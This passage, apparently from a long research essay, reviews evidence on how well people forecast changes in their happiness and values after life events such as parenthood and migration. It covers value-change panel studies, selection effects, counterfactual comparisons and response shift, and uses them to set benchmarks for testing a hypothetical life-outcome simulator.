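Paul's argument concerns subjective value, her term for the value of living through an outcome. Mathony and Messerli argue that a higher happiness rating reflects a better outcome, though they don't claim that happiness and subjective value are the same thing. They also argue that Paul uses surveys of parents' wellbeing as evidence about subjective value. McCoy and Ullman had already hinted at a link between Paul's argument and affective forecasting. They largely accept her view that people can't correctly predict how a transformative experience will change them.

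One reason for doubt is that people can forecast their happiness without imagining anything. Ruth could reason that new parents are usually tired and that tired people are usually less happy, and so predict that she will be a 4 out of 7. Mathony and Messerli think people more naturally answer by imagining themselves in the situation, but they concede that no data rule out the other method. If people do use it, accurate forecasts wouldn't count against Paul, whose claim is about imagination. They would still be a good standard for a simulator, which only needs to be compared with the best forecast Ruth can make by any method.

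A deeper disagreement is about what makes an experience valuable. Kauppinen, in *What's So Great About Experience?*, quotes Paul as saying that the values of experiences "are not merely values of pleasure and pain". Paul thinks that a rich experience can be valuable for other reasons, and that discovering what an experience is like has its own value. Kauppinen replies that someone who sat attentively through *Macbeth*, but neither enjoyed it nor learned anything from it, would have got nothing out of the experience, however rich it was. On his view, Ruth only needs to know how much parenthood would contribute to her happiness, not exactly what it is like, and this is close to what the questionnaires measure.

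But Kauppinen also thinks experience is a poor basis for major decisions. He thinks relationships, achievements and a meaningful life usually matter more, and that people should choose the option that best continues their life story. So although he defends happiness as the measure of experience, he would not want Ruth to decide by it alone.

A happiness rating also misses changes in a person's core preferences. Ruth might predict a happiness rating of 6 out of 7 because she imagines still enjoying her independence after having a child, then rate herself a 6 because she has come to love quiet evenings at home. Her forecast would count as perfect in the happiness studies.

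### Forecasting one's own values

A small result from the 1998 election study comes closer to values. Before the vote, supporters of the losing candidate, Ann Richards, rated how good a governor George W. Bush would be. On average, they gave him 2.93 out of 7 and predicted that they would give him the same rating a month after the election if he won. A month after he won, their average rating was 3.60, although he had not yet taken office. An opinion of a politician can shift more easily than a basic value, but this result does not depend on anyone's memory.

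The best-known study of how people forecast their values relies on memory. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) questioned more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and preferences. For values, people rated the importance of each of the ten Schwartz values to them. Some then answered as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to ten years later. The researchers could compare, for example, the change that 30-year-olds predicted by age 40 with the change that 40-year-olds remembered since age 30.

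Young, middle-aged and old people all remembered changing more over the past ten years than people ten years younger expected to change over the next ten. Quoidbach and colleagues called this the end-of-history illusion, because people seemed to think they had only recently become the person they would remain. The illusion may also cost people money. In another of their studies, people would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but others would pay only $80 to see a band now that had been their favourite ten years earlier.

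This suggests that Ruth may predict she will still put self-direction first partly because people generally fail to expect change. But the gap between the two groups could have other causes.

The 40-year-olds may remember more change than there was. Patients did so in a kidney transplant study that Coleman describes. They expected the operation to raise their quality of life by about 25 points out of 100, but their ratings rose by 15. Afterwards, they remembered their earlier quality of life as much lower than they had rated it at the time, which made the improvement look bigger. They may also have started using the scale differently. If people's memories of their old values are similarly distorted, some of the end-of-history gap comes from errors in memory.

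A sensible forecast can also look like an expectation of no change. Suppose Ruth is certain that the importance she gives to tradition will move by one point, but thinks a rise and a fall are equally likely. Her best single forecast is her present score, because that minimises her expected squared error. A researcher would record a predicted change of zero, although she expects to change by one point. Asking how much she expects to change, in either direction, would avoid this.

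To address the problem of memory, Quoidbach and colleagues used a large American panel study that had measured the same people's personality traits about ten years apart. The measured changes were closer to what people remembered than to what they predicted, which suggests that the forecasts were too low. But the comparison covered traits, not values, and measurement error may have contributed to the result. If a questionnaire has a test-retest reliability of 0.80 and nobody's true score changes, people's scores on two occasions will still differ by about half a standard deviation on average, ignoring direction. A forecast that someone makes right after giving their present answers contains much less of this error, so it will tend to show less change even when it is right.

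People probably underestimate how much their values will change, but the end-of-history studies can't show by how much. Researchers have yet to test this directly, which would involve asking people to forecast their values, asking the same people about their values ten years later, and correcting for measurement error.

People overestimate how much events will affect their happiness, but they may underestimate how much events will change their values. Both mistakes could come from imagining their present selves in the new situation, without accounting for how they will get used to it and come to care about different things.

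### Asking someone who has been there

People can predict their feelings about an event more accurately from another person's report of it than by imagining it themselves. In *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice*, Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues (2009) asked female students to predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date with a particular man. Those who saw only how much another female student had enjoyed her date with him predicted more accurately than those who saw his photograph and a profile. In a second experiment, 88 students predicted how they would react to another student's evaluation of them, with the same result. In both experiments, participants wrongly believed that information about the event itself would help them more.

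This supports Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa's argument that testimony can tell people how much they would value an experience without teaching them what it is like. The women who relied on a stranger's rating knew almost nothing about the man. But a speed date is a much easier case than parenthood, because both women were students at the same university and spent five minutes with the same man. A mother who tells Ruth about her life is describing life with a different child from the one Ruth would have. The experiments also tested predictions of how people would feel within minutes, not what they would value years later.

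One person's report is a rather poor forecast even under good conditions. Suppose people's reactions vary around their group's average with a variance of 1. If Ruth uses one randomly chosen member's reaction as her forecast, the expected squared error is 2, with 1 from her own distance from the average and 1 from the other person's. Averaging k people's reactions reduces this to 1 + 1/k, which is 1.1 for ten people and close to 1 for a thousand. When people's imagined forecasts are less accurate than a single report, they are probably much less accurate than the average of many reports.

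### What a simulator must beat

For happiness, Ruth's uncorrected forecast is too weak a baseline for judging a simulator. People tend to exaggerate how much events will affect their general happiness, so a simulator could do better than Ruth just by predicting smaller effects for everyone. Researchers should first check that she understood the question, then shrink her forecast by the amount that earlier groups exaggerated theirs. They could also have her fill in the diary before she makes the forecast.

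People seem to expect their values to change very little, so her own forecast of them may be little better than the no-change baseline. If so, a simulation that beats her forecast would provide little evidence beyond what beating the baseline already provides. The average change among similar parents is still likely to be the harder test.

Ruth may still know things about herself that are not in any simulator's data, such as how she felt during a fortnight of looking after her nephew, so the researchers should also check whether the simulator adds anything to her own forecast. Suppose that people's own forecasts and the simulator's each correlate at 0.40 with people's actual changes. If the two forecasts correlate at only 0.20 with each other, the best weighted combination correlates at about 0.52 with those changes. If they correlate at 0.90 with each other, the combination reaches only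 0.41. A simulator trained mainly on what childless people write about how they imagine parenthood could easily fall into the second case, because it would probably repeat Ruth's own mistakes.

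## How much values change after major life events

The more people's values change, the more wrong they are to expect them to stay the same. Researchers measure this change by giving the same people a values questionnaire before and after an event, or a few years apart. Their results also indicate how much change there is for Ruth's simulator to predict.

Bardi, Lee and colleagues (2009), in *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, reported four such studies:

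| Participants | Interval | Questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| 811 school students in and around Germany, average age 15 | 9 months | 40 portraits |
| 129 students at the University of Kent | 1 year | 56 values to rate |
| 119 students at the University of Kent | 3 months | 56 values to rate |
| 135 Australian adults aged 18 to 67 | 2 years | Choosing the most and least important values from sets of six |

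In all four studies, values that are close together on Schwartz's circle tended to rise or fall together, while values on opposite sides tended to change in opposite directions. Someone who came to care more about security would usually come to care slightly more about conformity too, and less about self-direction. Bardi and colleagues explain this with the example of an employee whose boss asks her to do something objectionable. If conformity and self-direction had both become more important to her, she would feel torn every time this happened, and one of them would eventually become less important to her.

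The changes fitted Schwartz's circular model of values fairly loosely. Universalism and benevolence swapped places in three of the studies. Among the students followed for three months, those who came to value stimulation more tended to value hedonism less, although the two values are adjacent in the model. In each study, the two main dimensions of the changes explained only 33 to 36 per cent of their variance. Three of the studies used centred scores, which force some values to fall when others rise, though centring doesn't determine which ones.

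The pattern offers an easy way to check a simulator. If the parents it models usually come to value both security and stimulation more, it is probably flawed. But a simulator could reproduce the usual pattern and still be wrong about how Ruth's values would change.

Participants in the Australian study also reported life events. Each event was worth a fixed number of points, from 20 for changing schools to 100 for the death of a spouse. People with more points tended to have changed more overall, regardless of direction. The correlation was .25, so the events accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in how much people changed. The correlation with age was weaker, at −.15.

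Bardi and colleagues looked at 11 values separately and found that events predicted the amount of change in only one, tradition, but not whether it would rise or fall. They suggest that a shock makes some people more devout and leads others to abandon religion. That is plausible, but one significant result in 11 tests (p = .04) could easily be chance.

### Having a child

The closest evidence to Ruth's case comes from a Finnish study by Lönnqvist, Leikas and Verkasalo (2018). *Exploring the roles of human values and self-discrepancies in postnatal depression* (Smith, 2023) cites it as showing that mothers valued conservation more after the birth of a child and that fathers did not. *How Your Values Change Over a Lifetime*, a guide from Sociotype, a website that offers values tests, says the study followed couples from the start of pregnancy until three months after the birth. Neither account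 gives the size of the shift, so they can be used to check only the direction of a simulator's prediction.

The direction fits Ruth's move from self-direction to security in the story. However, an average shift towards conservation doesn't mean that many mothers cross the whole circle as she did. Three months is also a short follow-up for testing a simulator that predicts Ruth's values three years after a birth, since caring for a newborn is very different from caring for a three-year-old.

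Life goals seem to change less. Ellwood (2021), in *Mothers are less likely to endorse status related life goals*, describes a Dutch study by Caroline Wehner and colleagues that found people's goals stayed relatively stable when they became parents. Women who later had a child cared less about improving their status, even beforehand, than women who did not. A simulator trained only on one-off surveys of mothers and childless women might treat this difference as an effect of motherhood and wrongly predict that having a child would make Ruth less ambitious.

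Some attitudes take longer to change. *How Entry into Parenthood Shapes Gender Role Attitudes* (2017) used British panel data on how people think couples should divide paid and unpaid work. On average, women's views became more conservative after they had a child, while men's did not. The change in women appeared only some time after the birth, so a three-month study could have missed it. The shift was large among women and men who had held progressive views beforehand. Part of that shift could have happened without a child, because people with extreme first scores tend to score closer to the average the next time.

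Other changes reverse. Zoch (2025) found that parents' concern about the environment fell slightly in the first years after a birth, but the effect then faded and became slightly positive. A simulator could therefore predict Ruth's values correctly one year after a birth but not at three years, or vice versa.

*Attitudes to work and parenthood* used a three-wave survey of young adults in Sweden and found that changes such as moving in with a partner or having a child shifted attitudes to parenthood and to careers in opposite directions. This resembles the trade-off between opposed values in Bardi and colleagues' studies. But attitudes to housework, careers or the climate are narrower than basic values, and can change because someone's circumstances have changed. Someone could decide that part-time work suits their family and still value independence as much as before.

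### Moving to another country

Migration is easier to study than many events because people often plan it well in advance. Lönnqvist, Leikas and colleagues (*The Mixed Blessings of Migration*, 2015) recruited people of Finnish descent in Russia who were taking Finnish language courses before moving to Finland. The study measured life satisfaction and self-esteem, not values. Only 85 of the original 225 participants were still taking part three years after the move. If people who had settled in well were easier to keep in touch with, the results would overstate how well migrants fared.

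Lönnqvist, Jasinskaja-Lahti and Verkasalo studied the values of such migrants in *Personal Values Before and After Migration* (2011). Their follow-up, *Rebound Effect in Personal Values* (2013), is named for the tendency of values to move back towards their earlier levels. Bardi and colleagues describe a similar rebound in a study of the 11 September 2001 attacks, after which people valued security more for a time and then returned to their previous level. For events like these, a forecast of no change could be inaccurate after a few months but accurate after a few years.

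### The 2026 meta-analysis

Pop and David (2026), in *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?*, combined 35 studies, each with 36 to 54,931 participants. The life events were formal education, emigration, war, terrorist attacks, economic crises, new babies and the move from school to work. They also included deliberate attempts to change people's values and the mere passing of time.

The overall effect was 0.328 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call small. I², the share of the variation between results that chance in sampling doesn't explain, was 97.7 per cent. Pop and David consider this too high for the overall figure to describe the effect of events in general, so they also report results for four groups of values:

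| | All combined | Education | Emigration | Time alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | 0.32 | 0.31 | Not reported | 0.37 |
| Conservation | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Self-enhancement | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Openness to change | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.36 |

The largest effect was a change of 0.94 in conservation values after war or terrorism, based on only three samples. The next largest was a change of 0.79 in the same values after economic events, based on two samples.

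For three of the four groups of values, time alone (the last column) was associated with more change than education, emigration or everything combined, which makes the other columns hard to interpret. Pop and David accept that the passing of time could explain part of the change they found after long-lasting events such as education and emigration. A benchmark for an event therefore requires knowing how much similar people changed over the same period without experiencing that event.

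The figures also seem to measure how much values changed, not in which direction. All of them are positive, which would be very odd if a positive number meant a rise, because opposed values tend to move in opposite directions. Pop and David call some of the changes increases, but they also say they tested for an effect without predicting its direction.

Ignoring the direction of change can create an apparent effect where there is none. Suppose a study tests 36 people twice and their values haven't changed. If the analysis treats the two sets of scores as separate groups, the standard error of the difference is about 0.24, and the average absolute difference will be about 0.19. With 5,000 people, it would be about 0.02. Chance is therefore unlikely to account for all of the 0.328, but it could have inflated the contribution of the smaller studies.

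None of this gives Ruth a benchmark for parenthood. Pop and David looked for an effect of new babies, but their tables list only significant results from more than one study, and new babies aren't listed.

*Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood*, an earlier systematic review of 25 adult samples, is a better guide to how cautious a forecast should be. It found that people mostly kept their positions relative to one another on values, even through potentially life-changing transitions. Changes in values were small and seldom matched predictions from theories or comparisons between age groups.

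### What eleven more years do

*Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) gives a clearer idea of how much values change without any particular event. A representative Dutch panel of 10,860 people aged 25 to 70 rated a list of 34 values between 2008 and 2019, answering about three times each on average. The researchers could use the list to measure seven of Schwartz's ten values, but not security, tradition or power.

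The average changes within people, in standard deviations per year, were:

- universalism, +0.021;
- hedonism, +0.008;
- stimulation, −0.015;
- achievement, −0.015.

Conformity, benevolence and self-direction showed no significant average change. Even the fastest average change in any value adds up to only about 0.06 standard deviations in three years, or 0.23 in eleven. Younger adults generally changed faster, and usually came to care more about other people and less about excitement and success. If a simulator predicted that Ruth would change slightly in this way after having a child, the prediction might be right only because she would be three years older.

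Smallenbroek and Stanciu also found that about half of the variation in scores was between the same person's answers on different occasions, which they describe as change within individuals. This figure probably overstates how much people's values changed, because it includes measurement error. When their model gave each person a straight-line trend, these trends accounted for only 1 to 2 per cent of the variation. Most of the variation within individuals was therefore temporary, irregular or error.

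Comparing people of different ages can give the wrong direction of change. Smallenbroek and Stanciu describe a New Zealand study by Milfont and colleagues in which older people valued conservation more than younger people did, yet individuals came to value it less over three years. Participants also came to value self-transcendence less, whereas people in the Dutch panel came to place more value on universalism, which is part of self-transcendence. Even the effect of getting older may therefore vary between countries or periods, so a developer shouldn't assume that a trend from one panel will hold for Ruth.

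### Personality traits after the same events

Researchers have far more data on personality traits than on values. *Life events and personality trait change* (Haehner, Krämer and colleagues, 2025) combined seven panel studies with 196,256 participants in Australia, the United States, Germany and the Netherlands. It covered ten events, including marriage, divorce, childbirth, unemployment and retirement. For each event, the researchers compared each person's trait scores in the years around it with that person's scores at other times, adjusting for age.

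The statistically significant changes in traits averaged only 0.05 standard deviations. This average excludes changes too small to reach significance, so the typical effect was even smaller. Changes in life satisfaction were larger, averaging 0.13 and reaching 0.47 in the year after a partner's death. Most changes had become negligible more than two years after the event.

Having a child was associated with a fall in openness to experience of 0.09 standard deviations a year later and 0.07 two years later. Life satisfaction was 0.16 standard deviations higher a year after the birth and 0.08 higher after two years. In the main analysis, the only significant change more than two years after the birth was a fall of 0.01 in conscientiousness. These averages come from 16,419 people who had a child, so they are much more precise than any available estimates for values.

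Haehner and colleagues had also predicted the direction of many of the changes from an earlier meta-analysis. Some predictions were correct, such as a fall in openness after marriage, but overall their hypotheses did not match the results. Even with theory and data from dozens of studies, the researchers couldn't reliably predict even the average direction of change. A language model trained on the same literature might do no better.

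The trait results can't simply replace missing results on values, because even closely related traits and values overlap only partly. But the trait results show how small average effects can be when samples are large and researchers compare people with themselves.

### Events without a usable benchmark

A usable benchmark would need scores from the same people before and after an event, a comparison with similar people who didn't experience it, and a follow-up as long as the simulator's forecast. Few events have values data that come close to meeting these requirements. Education has the most studies in Pop and David's review, but many of the students were also growing up, which could itself change their values. War and economic crises have only two or three samples each, and they affect whole countries, so it is hard to find people who lived through the same years without experiencing them.

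Pop and David don't list divorce, bereavement, serious illness or retirement among the events their studies covered. Haehner and colleagues have good data on three of these, but only for traits, life satisfaction and self-esteem. Bardi and colleagues' Australian study included many such events but added them into a single score, so it can't show the effect of any one event.

Studies provide some evidence of the direction in which Schwartz values change after people become parents, but no good estimate of how far they move over three years. In a doctoral thesis on first-time mothers, *Value Fulfilment, Value Change and Well-Being during Pregnancy and Postpartum*, McHugh wrote that there was "little or no research" on value change during pregnancy and after birth. The Finnish study has since helped fill that gap, but only for the first three months. A company that claims its simulator reproduces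 the known effect of parenthood on values should have to say which study it means.

### What small changes mean for a test

Small average changes make the no-change baseline hard to beat. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at .60 over the period of the forecast, which is about the figure Bardi and colleagues give for two years without any particular life change. The variance of people's measured changes is then 0.80. If the average change is d, the mean squared error of a no-change forecast is 0.80 + d². A forecast that adds the correct average to everyone's score reduces this to 0.80, so:

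skill of the average-change forecast = d² / (0.80 + d²)

The number of people needed to detect the average change also depends on d. For an 80 per cent chance of finding it at the usual 5 per cent significance level, it is roughly 7.85 × 0.80 / d². Applying both formulas to some of the figures above gives:

| Average change (d) | Where the figure comes from | Skill against no change | People needed |
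|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Average significant change in traits | 0.003 | 2,500 |
| 0.06 | Three years of change in universalism in the Dutch panel | 0.004 | 1,700 |
| 0.09 | Fall in openness to experience a year after a birth | 0.010 | 780 |
| 0.33 | Pop and David's overall effect, if it had a single direction | 0.12 | 60 |

In the first three rows, knowing the exact average change would hardly improve predictions for individuals compared with assuming that nobody changes. A simulator could therefore get the average effect of parenthood right and still be almost useless to Ruth.

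These numbers include only people who had the event and answered both times. Comparing them with an equally large group who did not have a child would take about twice as many people in each group. If 500 of the 1,000 adults in the test described earlier had a child, the researchers could expect to detect only an average change of at least about 0.11.

Finding enough new parents in a general survey is also difficult. In the Dutch data that Haehner and colleagues used, only 818 of 16,482 people had a child at a time that suited the analysis. At that rate, finding 2,500 new parents would take a panel of about 50,000 people. If new parents dropped out as often as the migrants to Finland did, the panel would need to be more than twice that size.

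### Large changes in opposite directions

Individuals can change a lot even when the average change is small. If half of new parents become more traditional and the other half become less so by the same amount, the average change is zero. Haehner and colleagues warn that their averages may hide lasting changes in some people, because two people can experience the same kind of event very differently. For example, Ruth, who spent a winter in hospital with her son, and her healthy neighbour would both count as having had a child.

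Individual people's values seem to change much more than the averages do, though it is unclear how much more. Bardi and colleagues put the test-retest reliability of values at around .90 over a month, while Smallenbroek and Stanciu give an average of .75 over six weeks. Both cite reviews by Schwartz from 2005. With the stability of .60 used above, the first figure implies that true changes have a standard deviation of about 0.77, and the second implies about 0.55. Either is many times larger than the average changes in the Dutch panel. The difference in reliability matters for judging a simulator, because the highest possible correlation between people's true and measured changes is 0.87 with the first figure and 0.61 with the second.

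Those figures describe people in general, so they don't show that events cause the large changes. If an event pushes people in opposite directions, their changes should vary more than those of similar people who didn't experience it. Bardi and colleagues report a similar pattern among the Australian adults. Correlations between first and second scores ranged from .36 to .68 for the half who had experienced less upheaval, compared with .26 to .58 for the whole sample. With 135 people, this is only weak evidence.

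Showing reliably that the same event changes people's values in different ways would take a very large study. Suppose having a child raises the importance of tradition by 0.3 standard deviations for half of parents and lowers it by 0.3 for the rest. The variance of measured changes would then be 0.89 among parents, compared with 0.80 among people without children. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need roughly 2,800 people in each group.

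Testing a simulator that could tell the two halves apart would be much easier. Its predictions would have a skill of about 0.10 against the no-change baseline (0.09/0.89) and would correlate at about 0.32 with the measured changes. Around 75 parents would be enough to detect that correlation, although comparing the simulator with stronger baselines would take more. Researchers can therefore test whether a simulator predicts individual change without waiting for a very large panel. An advantage that shows up only among thousands of parents is probably too small to help Ruth much.

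## What a later survey answer can and cannot show

Suppose Ruth rates security at 3.6 out of 6 before she has a child and at 4.6 three years after the birth. If a simulator predicted the 4.6, her later answer shows that it predicted her score correctly. But her answers don't show that it correctly simulated the effect of having a child, because she might have changed just as much without one, or she might now be using the scale differently.

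### Differences that were there beforehand

People choose many of the experiences a simulator would cover, and their existing values may influence those choices. In the Dutch study of life goals, for example, women who later had a child already cared less about status than other women did.

Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues (2014), in *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*, tried to separate this kind of selection from real change. In their second week of training, police recruits in England already valued conformity and power more, and self-direction less, than other British people their age. Nine months later, after they had carried out some police duties, none of these values had changed significantly. Researchers who surveyed them only then might have concluded that police work makes people conformist.

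Only 39 recruits answered both times, so the study could easily have missed a small change. The recruits and the general public also filled in different questionnaires, which may account for some of the initial gap.

The same researchers found that first-year psychology students in England valued power 1.19 points less than business students did on a nine-point scale. To check whether the first weeks of university had caused this, they questioned 107 prospective students 8 to 11 months before their courses began. The gap was already 1.29 points. Over the next two years, neither group changed significantly in the values the researchers expected their courses to affect.

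Their third study followed Polish migrants to Britain, and here selection could have reversed the apparent direction of change. The average importance of power, in centred scores, was:

| | Power |
|---|---|
| People in Poland | −0.67 |
| Migrants, within three months of arriving | −1.39 |
| The same migrants, 18 months later | −1.08 |
| People in Britain | −0.93 |

Power became more important to the migrants after the first survey. At the end of the study, however, they scored 0.41 lower on power than people in Poland, and someone who saw only that comparison might conclude that moving to Britain had made them care less about it.

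One-off surveys can't show whether an experience changed someone's values. *Value Adaptation Among Intra-European Migrants* (Rudnev, 2014) linked migrants' values to those common in their countries of birth and residence, and concluded that values are highly likely to change after a move. But its data were cross-sectional, recording each person only once, so migrants could also resemble their new neighbours because they chose a country that suited them.

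Even the Polish study may have started too late, because its first survey came after the move. Bardi and colleagues acknowledge that people might adjust their values between deciding on a change and making it. A survey of pregnant women would have the same weakness. Researchers can measure Ruth's starting point properly only if they question her while she is still undecided.

### Matching parents with similar people

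Researchers can't assign people at random to have children, so the best available way to correct for selection is usually to compare parents with childless people who were similar at the start. Stavrova, Reitz and Evans (2022), in *Temporal dynamics of interpersonal trust during the transition to parenthood*, did this with 387 first-time parents in a Dutch panel. They estimated each person's probability of becoming a parent (a propensity score) from age, sex, education, income, whether the person lived with a partner and how many surveys they had answered, then matched each parent with up to three people who had similar scores but remained childless.

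Each year, participants rated how far most people can be trusted, on a scale from 0 to 10. Trust is a belief rather than one of the Schwartz values, but the same design would work for values. People who began with more trust were not significantly more likely to become parents. After the birth, parents' trust rose by about 0.12 points a year.

Matching works only for characteristics that the researchers recorded, and these did not include whether people wanted children. It could therefore match Ruth, who is undecided, with a woman of the same age and income who had always been certain that she didn't want any. The groups also differed in their spread of ages. Both averaged 28 at the start, but the standard deviation was 5.2 years among the parents and 9.3 among their matches, so the childless group included more people who were much younger or older.

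A better comparison group for Ruth would be people who also wanted a child, or were undecided, and did not have one. This group would still be imperfect, because some of them would have tried and failed to conceive, and the disappointment might change their values too.

### The life nobody observes

Because nobody lives through both futures, researchers have to estimate from other people what Ruth would have valued without a child. Suppose they measure the importance of security in two matched groups:

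| | Before | Three years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New parents | 4.0 | 4.4 | +0.4 |
| Similar people without children | 4.0 | 4.2 | +0.2 |

The parents' scores rose by 0.4, but the scores of people who had no child also rose, by 0.2. The estimated average effect of having a child is therefore 0.2.

Ageing could produce a trend like this. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, used two long-running German panels and found that people's values kept changing until about age 40, with conservation values becoming more important. Many people have children during those years. Public events can also affect everyone at once. *Changes in value priorities due to the COVID-19 pandemic* describes a Polish study in which adults valued security more two weeks into the first lockdown, but the increase had faded by four weeks.

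The simulator should include the trend if Ruth wants to know what she will value as a mother, in which case the best simple forecast is 4.4. It should leave the trend out if she wants to know what difference a child would make, which is 0.2. A simulator trained only on data from parents might attribute the whole 0.4 to the child. It would then predict 4.0 for a childless Ruth instead of 4.2, doubling the apparent difference between her two futures. Testing it only on parents would not reveal the mistake, because it would still predict their scores correctly.

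Subtracting the trend assumes that the parents would have changed as much as their matches if they had not had a child. Researchers can partly check this by surveying both groups several times before any births. If the importance of security was already rising faster among the future parents than among their matches, the assumption is doubtful.

Stavrova and colleagues' main model has no term for change over time among the childless people, so it doesn't subtract a trend in this way. In a separate analysis, they found no conclusive evidence that trust was rising in that group. This is reassuring, but directly comparing the two trends would give stronger evidence that parenthood caused the rise.

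Even a perfect comparison of groups leaves the effects on individuals uncertain. In the example above, suppose that half of the parents changed by +0.8 and half by 0, while half of the childless people changed by +0.6 and half by −0.2. At least two explanations fit these results:

| | Change without a child | Change with a child | Effect of the child |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Explanation A:** first half | +0.6 | +0.8 | +0.2 |
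| **Explanation A:** second half | −0.2 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| **Explanation B:** first half | +0.6 | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| **Explanation B:** second half | −0.2 | +0.8 | +1.0 |

Having a child could have the same small effect on everyone (explanation A) or large effects in opposite directions on different people (explanation B). The survey results would look identical in both cases, however many people took part.

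Researchers can narrow the possibilities by finding a characteristic, measurable beforehand, that distinguishes the two halves, and then estimating an average effect for each. Stavrova and colleagues tried this with parents, whose trust changed in significantly different ways, but sex, age, education, income and having a partner didn't explain the differences.

### Changes in how people use the scale

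Ruth's answers could also change because of response shift, a change in how a person understands or uses a rating scale. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) traces the term to a 1979 study by Howard and colleagues of a programme meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, although in interviews they called the programme beneficial. Howard and colleagues suspected that the participants' idea of what counts as dogmatic had changed.

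Researchers usually describe three kinds of change:

- **Recalibration** is a change in a person's standard of measurement. Someone who rates their back pain at 5 out of 10 may rate the same pain at 3 after experiencing the much worse pain of renal colic. After a winter among more anxious parents on a hospital ward, Ruth might rate herself as less security-minded than before, even if she cares about security just as much.
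- **Reprioritization** is a change in the importance of the parts that make up whatever the person is rating. After a car crash that causes a permanent disability, relationships may come to matter more to someone's quality of life than physical abilities.
- **Reconceptualization** is a change in what the person takes the thing to be. Someone who has been depressed may start to count exhaustion as part of mental health. Ruth might once have taken "secure surroundings" to mean a quiet street, and now take it to mean living near a children's hospital.

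Recalibration and reconceptualization can make Ruth's scores misleading. Reprioritization is harder to classify, because Vanier and colleagues describe it in their table as a "change in the respondent's values", which is what the simulator is supposed to predict.

Suppose Ruth rates her family life at 8 out of 10 and her independence at 4, both before and after some event. If family makes up 30 per cent of her idea of a good life and independence 70 per cent, her overall rating is 5.2. If the weights swap after the event, it rises to 6.8. A doctor who wants to know whether her circumstances have improved should treat that rise as misleading, but a researcher testing a simulation of her later values needs to know about the change in weights that produced it.

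Vanier and colleagues define response shift as observed change that is not fully explained by change in what the researchers meant to measure. By that definition, a real change in the order of Ruth's values is not an error in a survey of values. But a single score may not reflect such a change. If a security score combines personal safety with public order, the score could stay the same while one becomes more important to her and the other less.

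Something like this may have happened to the police recruits. Their security scores nine months apart correlated at only .12, compared with .53 to .82 for the other nine values. Bardi and colleagues suggest that security became more important to some recruits and less important to others, because police officers protect the public but endanger themselves. The recruits might also have come to understand the word "security" differently. With 39 people, the true correlation could be as high as about .4, so chance may explain some of the gap too.

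People can also reorder their priorities for different reasons. *Response shifting*, a synthesis of 14 interview-based studies, includes patients who changed their priorities to compensate for poorer health, and others who had to give up earlier goals because of the severe effects of their treatment. A simulator should predict both kinds of change, whether or not the new priorities deserve as much trust as the old ones.

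### Asking people to rate their earlier selves again

To correct for recalibration, Howard and colleagues used the then-test, in which people rate their earlier state again by their present standards. Ruth originally rated security at 3.6 and now rates it at 4.6, a rise of 1.0. If she now rates her earlier security at 3.0, the then-test estimate of the real change is 1.6, and a shift in her standards hid the other 0.6.

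This works only if Ruth remembers what she used to be like. Vanier and colleagues describe a theory that people reconstruct the past by starting from their present state and adjusting for how much they think they must have changed. If Ruth believes that motherhood makes everyone more cautious, she may remember herself as more careless than she was.

Foad, Maio and Hanel (2020), in *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter*, found signs of such distortion when they asked British undergraduates to rate their past, present and future values. The students thought both self-transcendence and self-enhancement had become more important to them, although these values usually change in opposite directions. The comparison is inexact because many studies of real change use centred scores, whereas the students' raw ratings could all rise together. Still, the finding is a reason not to substitute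 remembered values for a survey taken at the time.

Health researchers have tried to limit the problem. *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, a study of knee surgery patients, counted a shift as meaningful only if it was at least a tenth of the scale. It acknowledges that no valid method can separate recalibration from faulty memory. *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change* goes further by adjusting the then-test for recall bias among older hospital patients.

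Ruth's researchers could try a similar adjustment by also asking her what score she gave three years ago. If she recalls 3.1 but actually gave 3.6, poor memory could account for most of the apparent 0.6 shift. This correction would be rough, because remembering an answer is a different task from judging one's earlier self.

Researchers could also avoid relying on memory by describing the same fictional people in every survey, such as a man who moves house after one burglary in his street, and asking how much each of them values security. If Ruth's ratings of the man fall, her standard has probably changed. *Critical examination of current response shift methods* warns that ratings can change for irrelevant reasons if the descriptions go beyond respondents' experience, so the characters should be in situations that people with and without children both know.

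Researchers can also use statistical models to look for questions that people have started to answer differently from other questions on the same subject. According to the same review, this requires assuming that most people shift in the same direction and that only a minority of the questions are affected. On the 21-portrait questionnaire, if people's answers to the two portraits for a value diverge, researchers can't tell which portrait people now understand differently.

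### Combining different questionnaires

Few panels contain enough new parents, so a simulator's makers may want to combine several. This is risky if the panels measure values in different ways. Smallenbroek and colleagues used a large German panel that measures conservation values by asking how important it is to have a happy partnership and children. That may be acceptable in a study of ageing, but it is circular in a study of parenthood. A woman who has just had a much-wanted baby could score higher on conservation without caring more about security, conformity or tradition.

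Smallenbroek and colleagues used a separate online survey of 1,027 people, which also included the 21 portraits, to check whether their questionnaires were comparable. They mapped which answers tended to go together and concluded that the questionnaires were comparable. But a single survey can't show whether scores on two questionnaires would change in the same way after the birth of a child. To test that, researchers would have to give both questionnaires to the same people before and after a birth.

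### When people answer, and who still answers

The apparent effect of parenthood can also depend on when researchers measure it. Adding together Stavrova and colleagues' estimates for the immediate shift, the first year and the yearly rise gives these changes in trust since just before the birth:

| Time since the birth | Change in trust (0–10 scale) |
|---|---|
| Three months | −0.05 |
| Three years | +0.15 |
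| Ten years | +0.99 |

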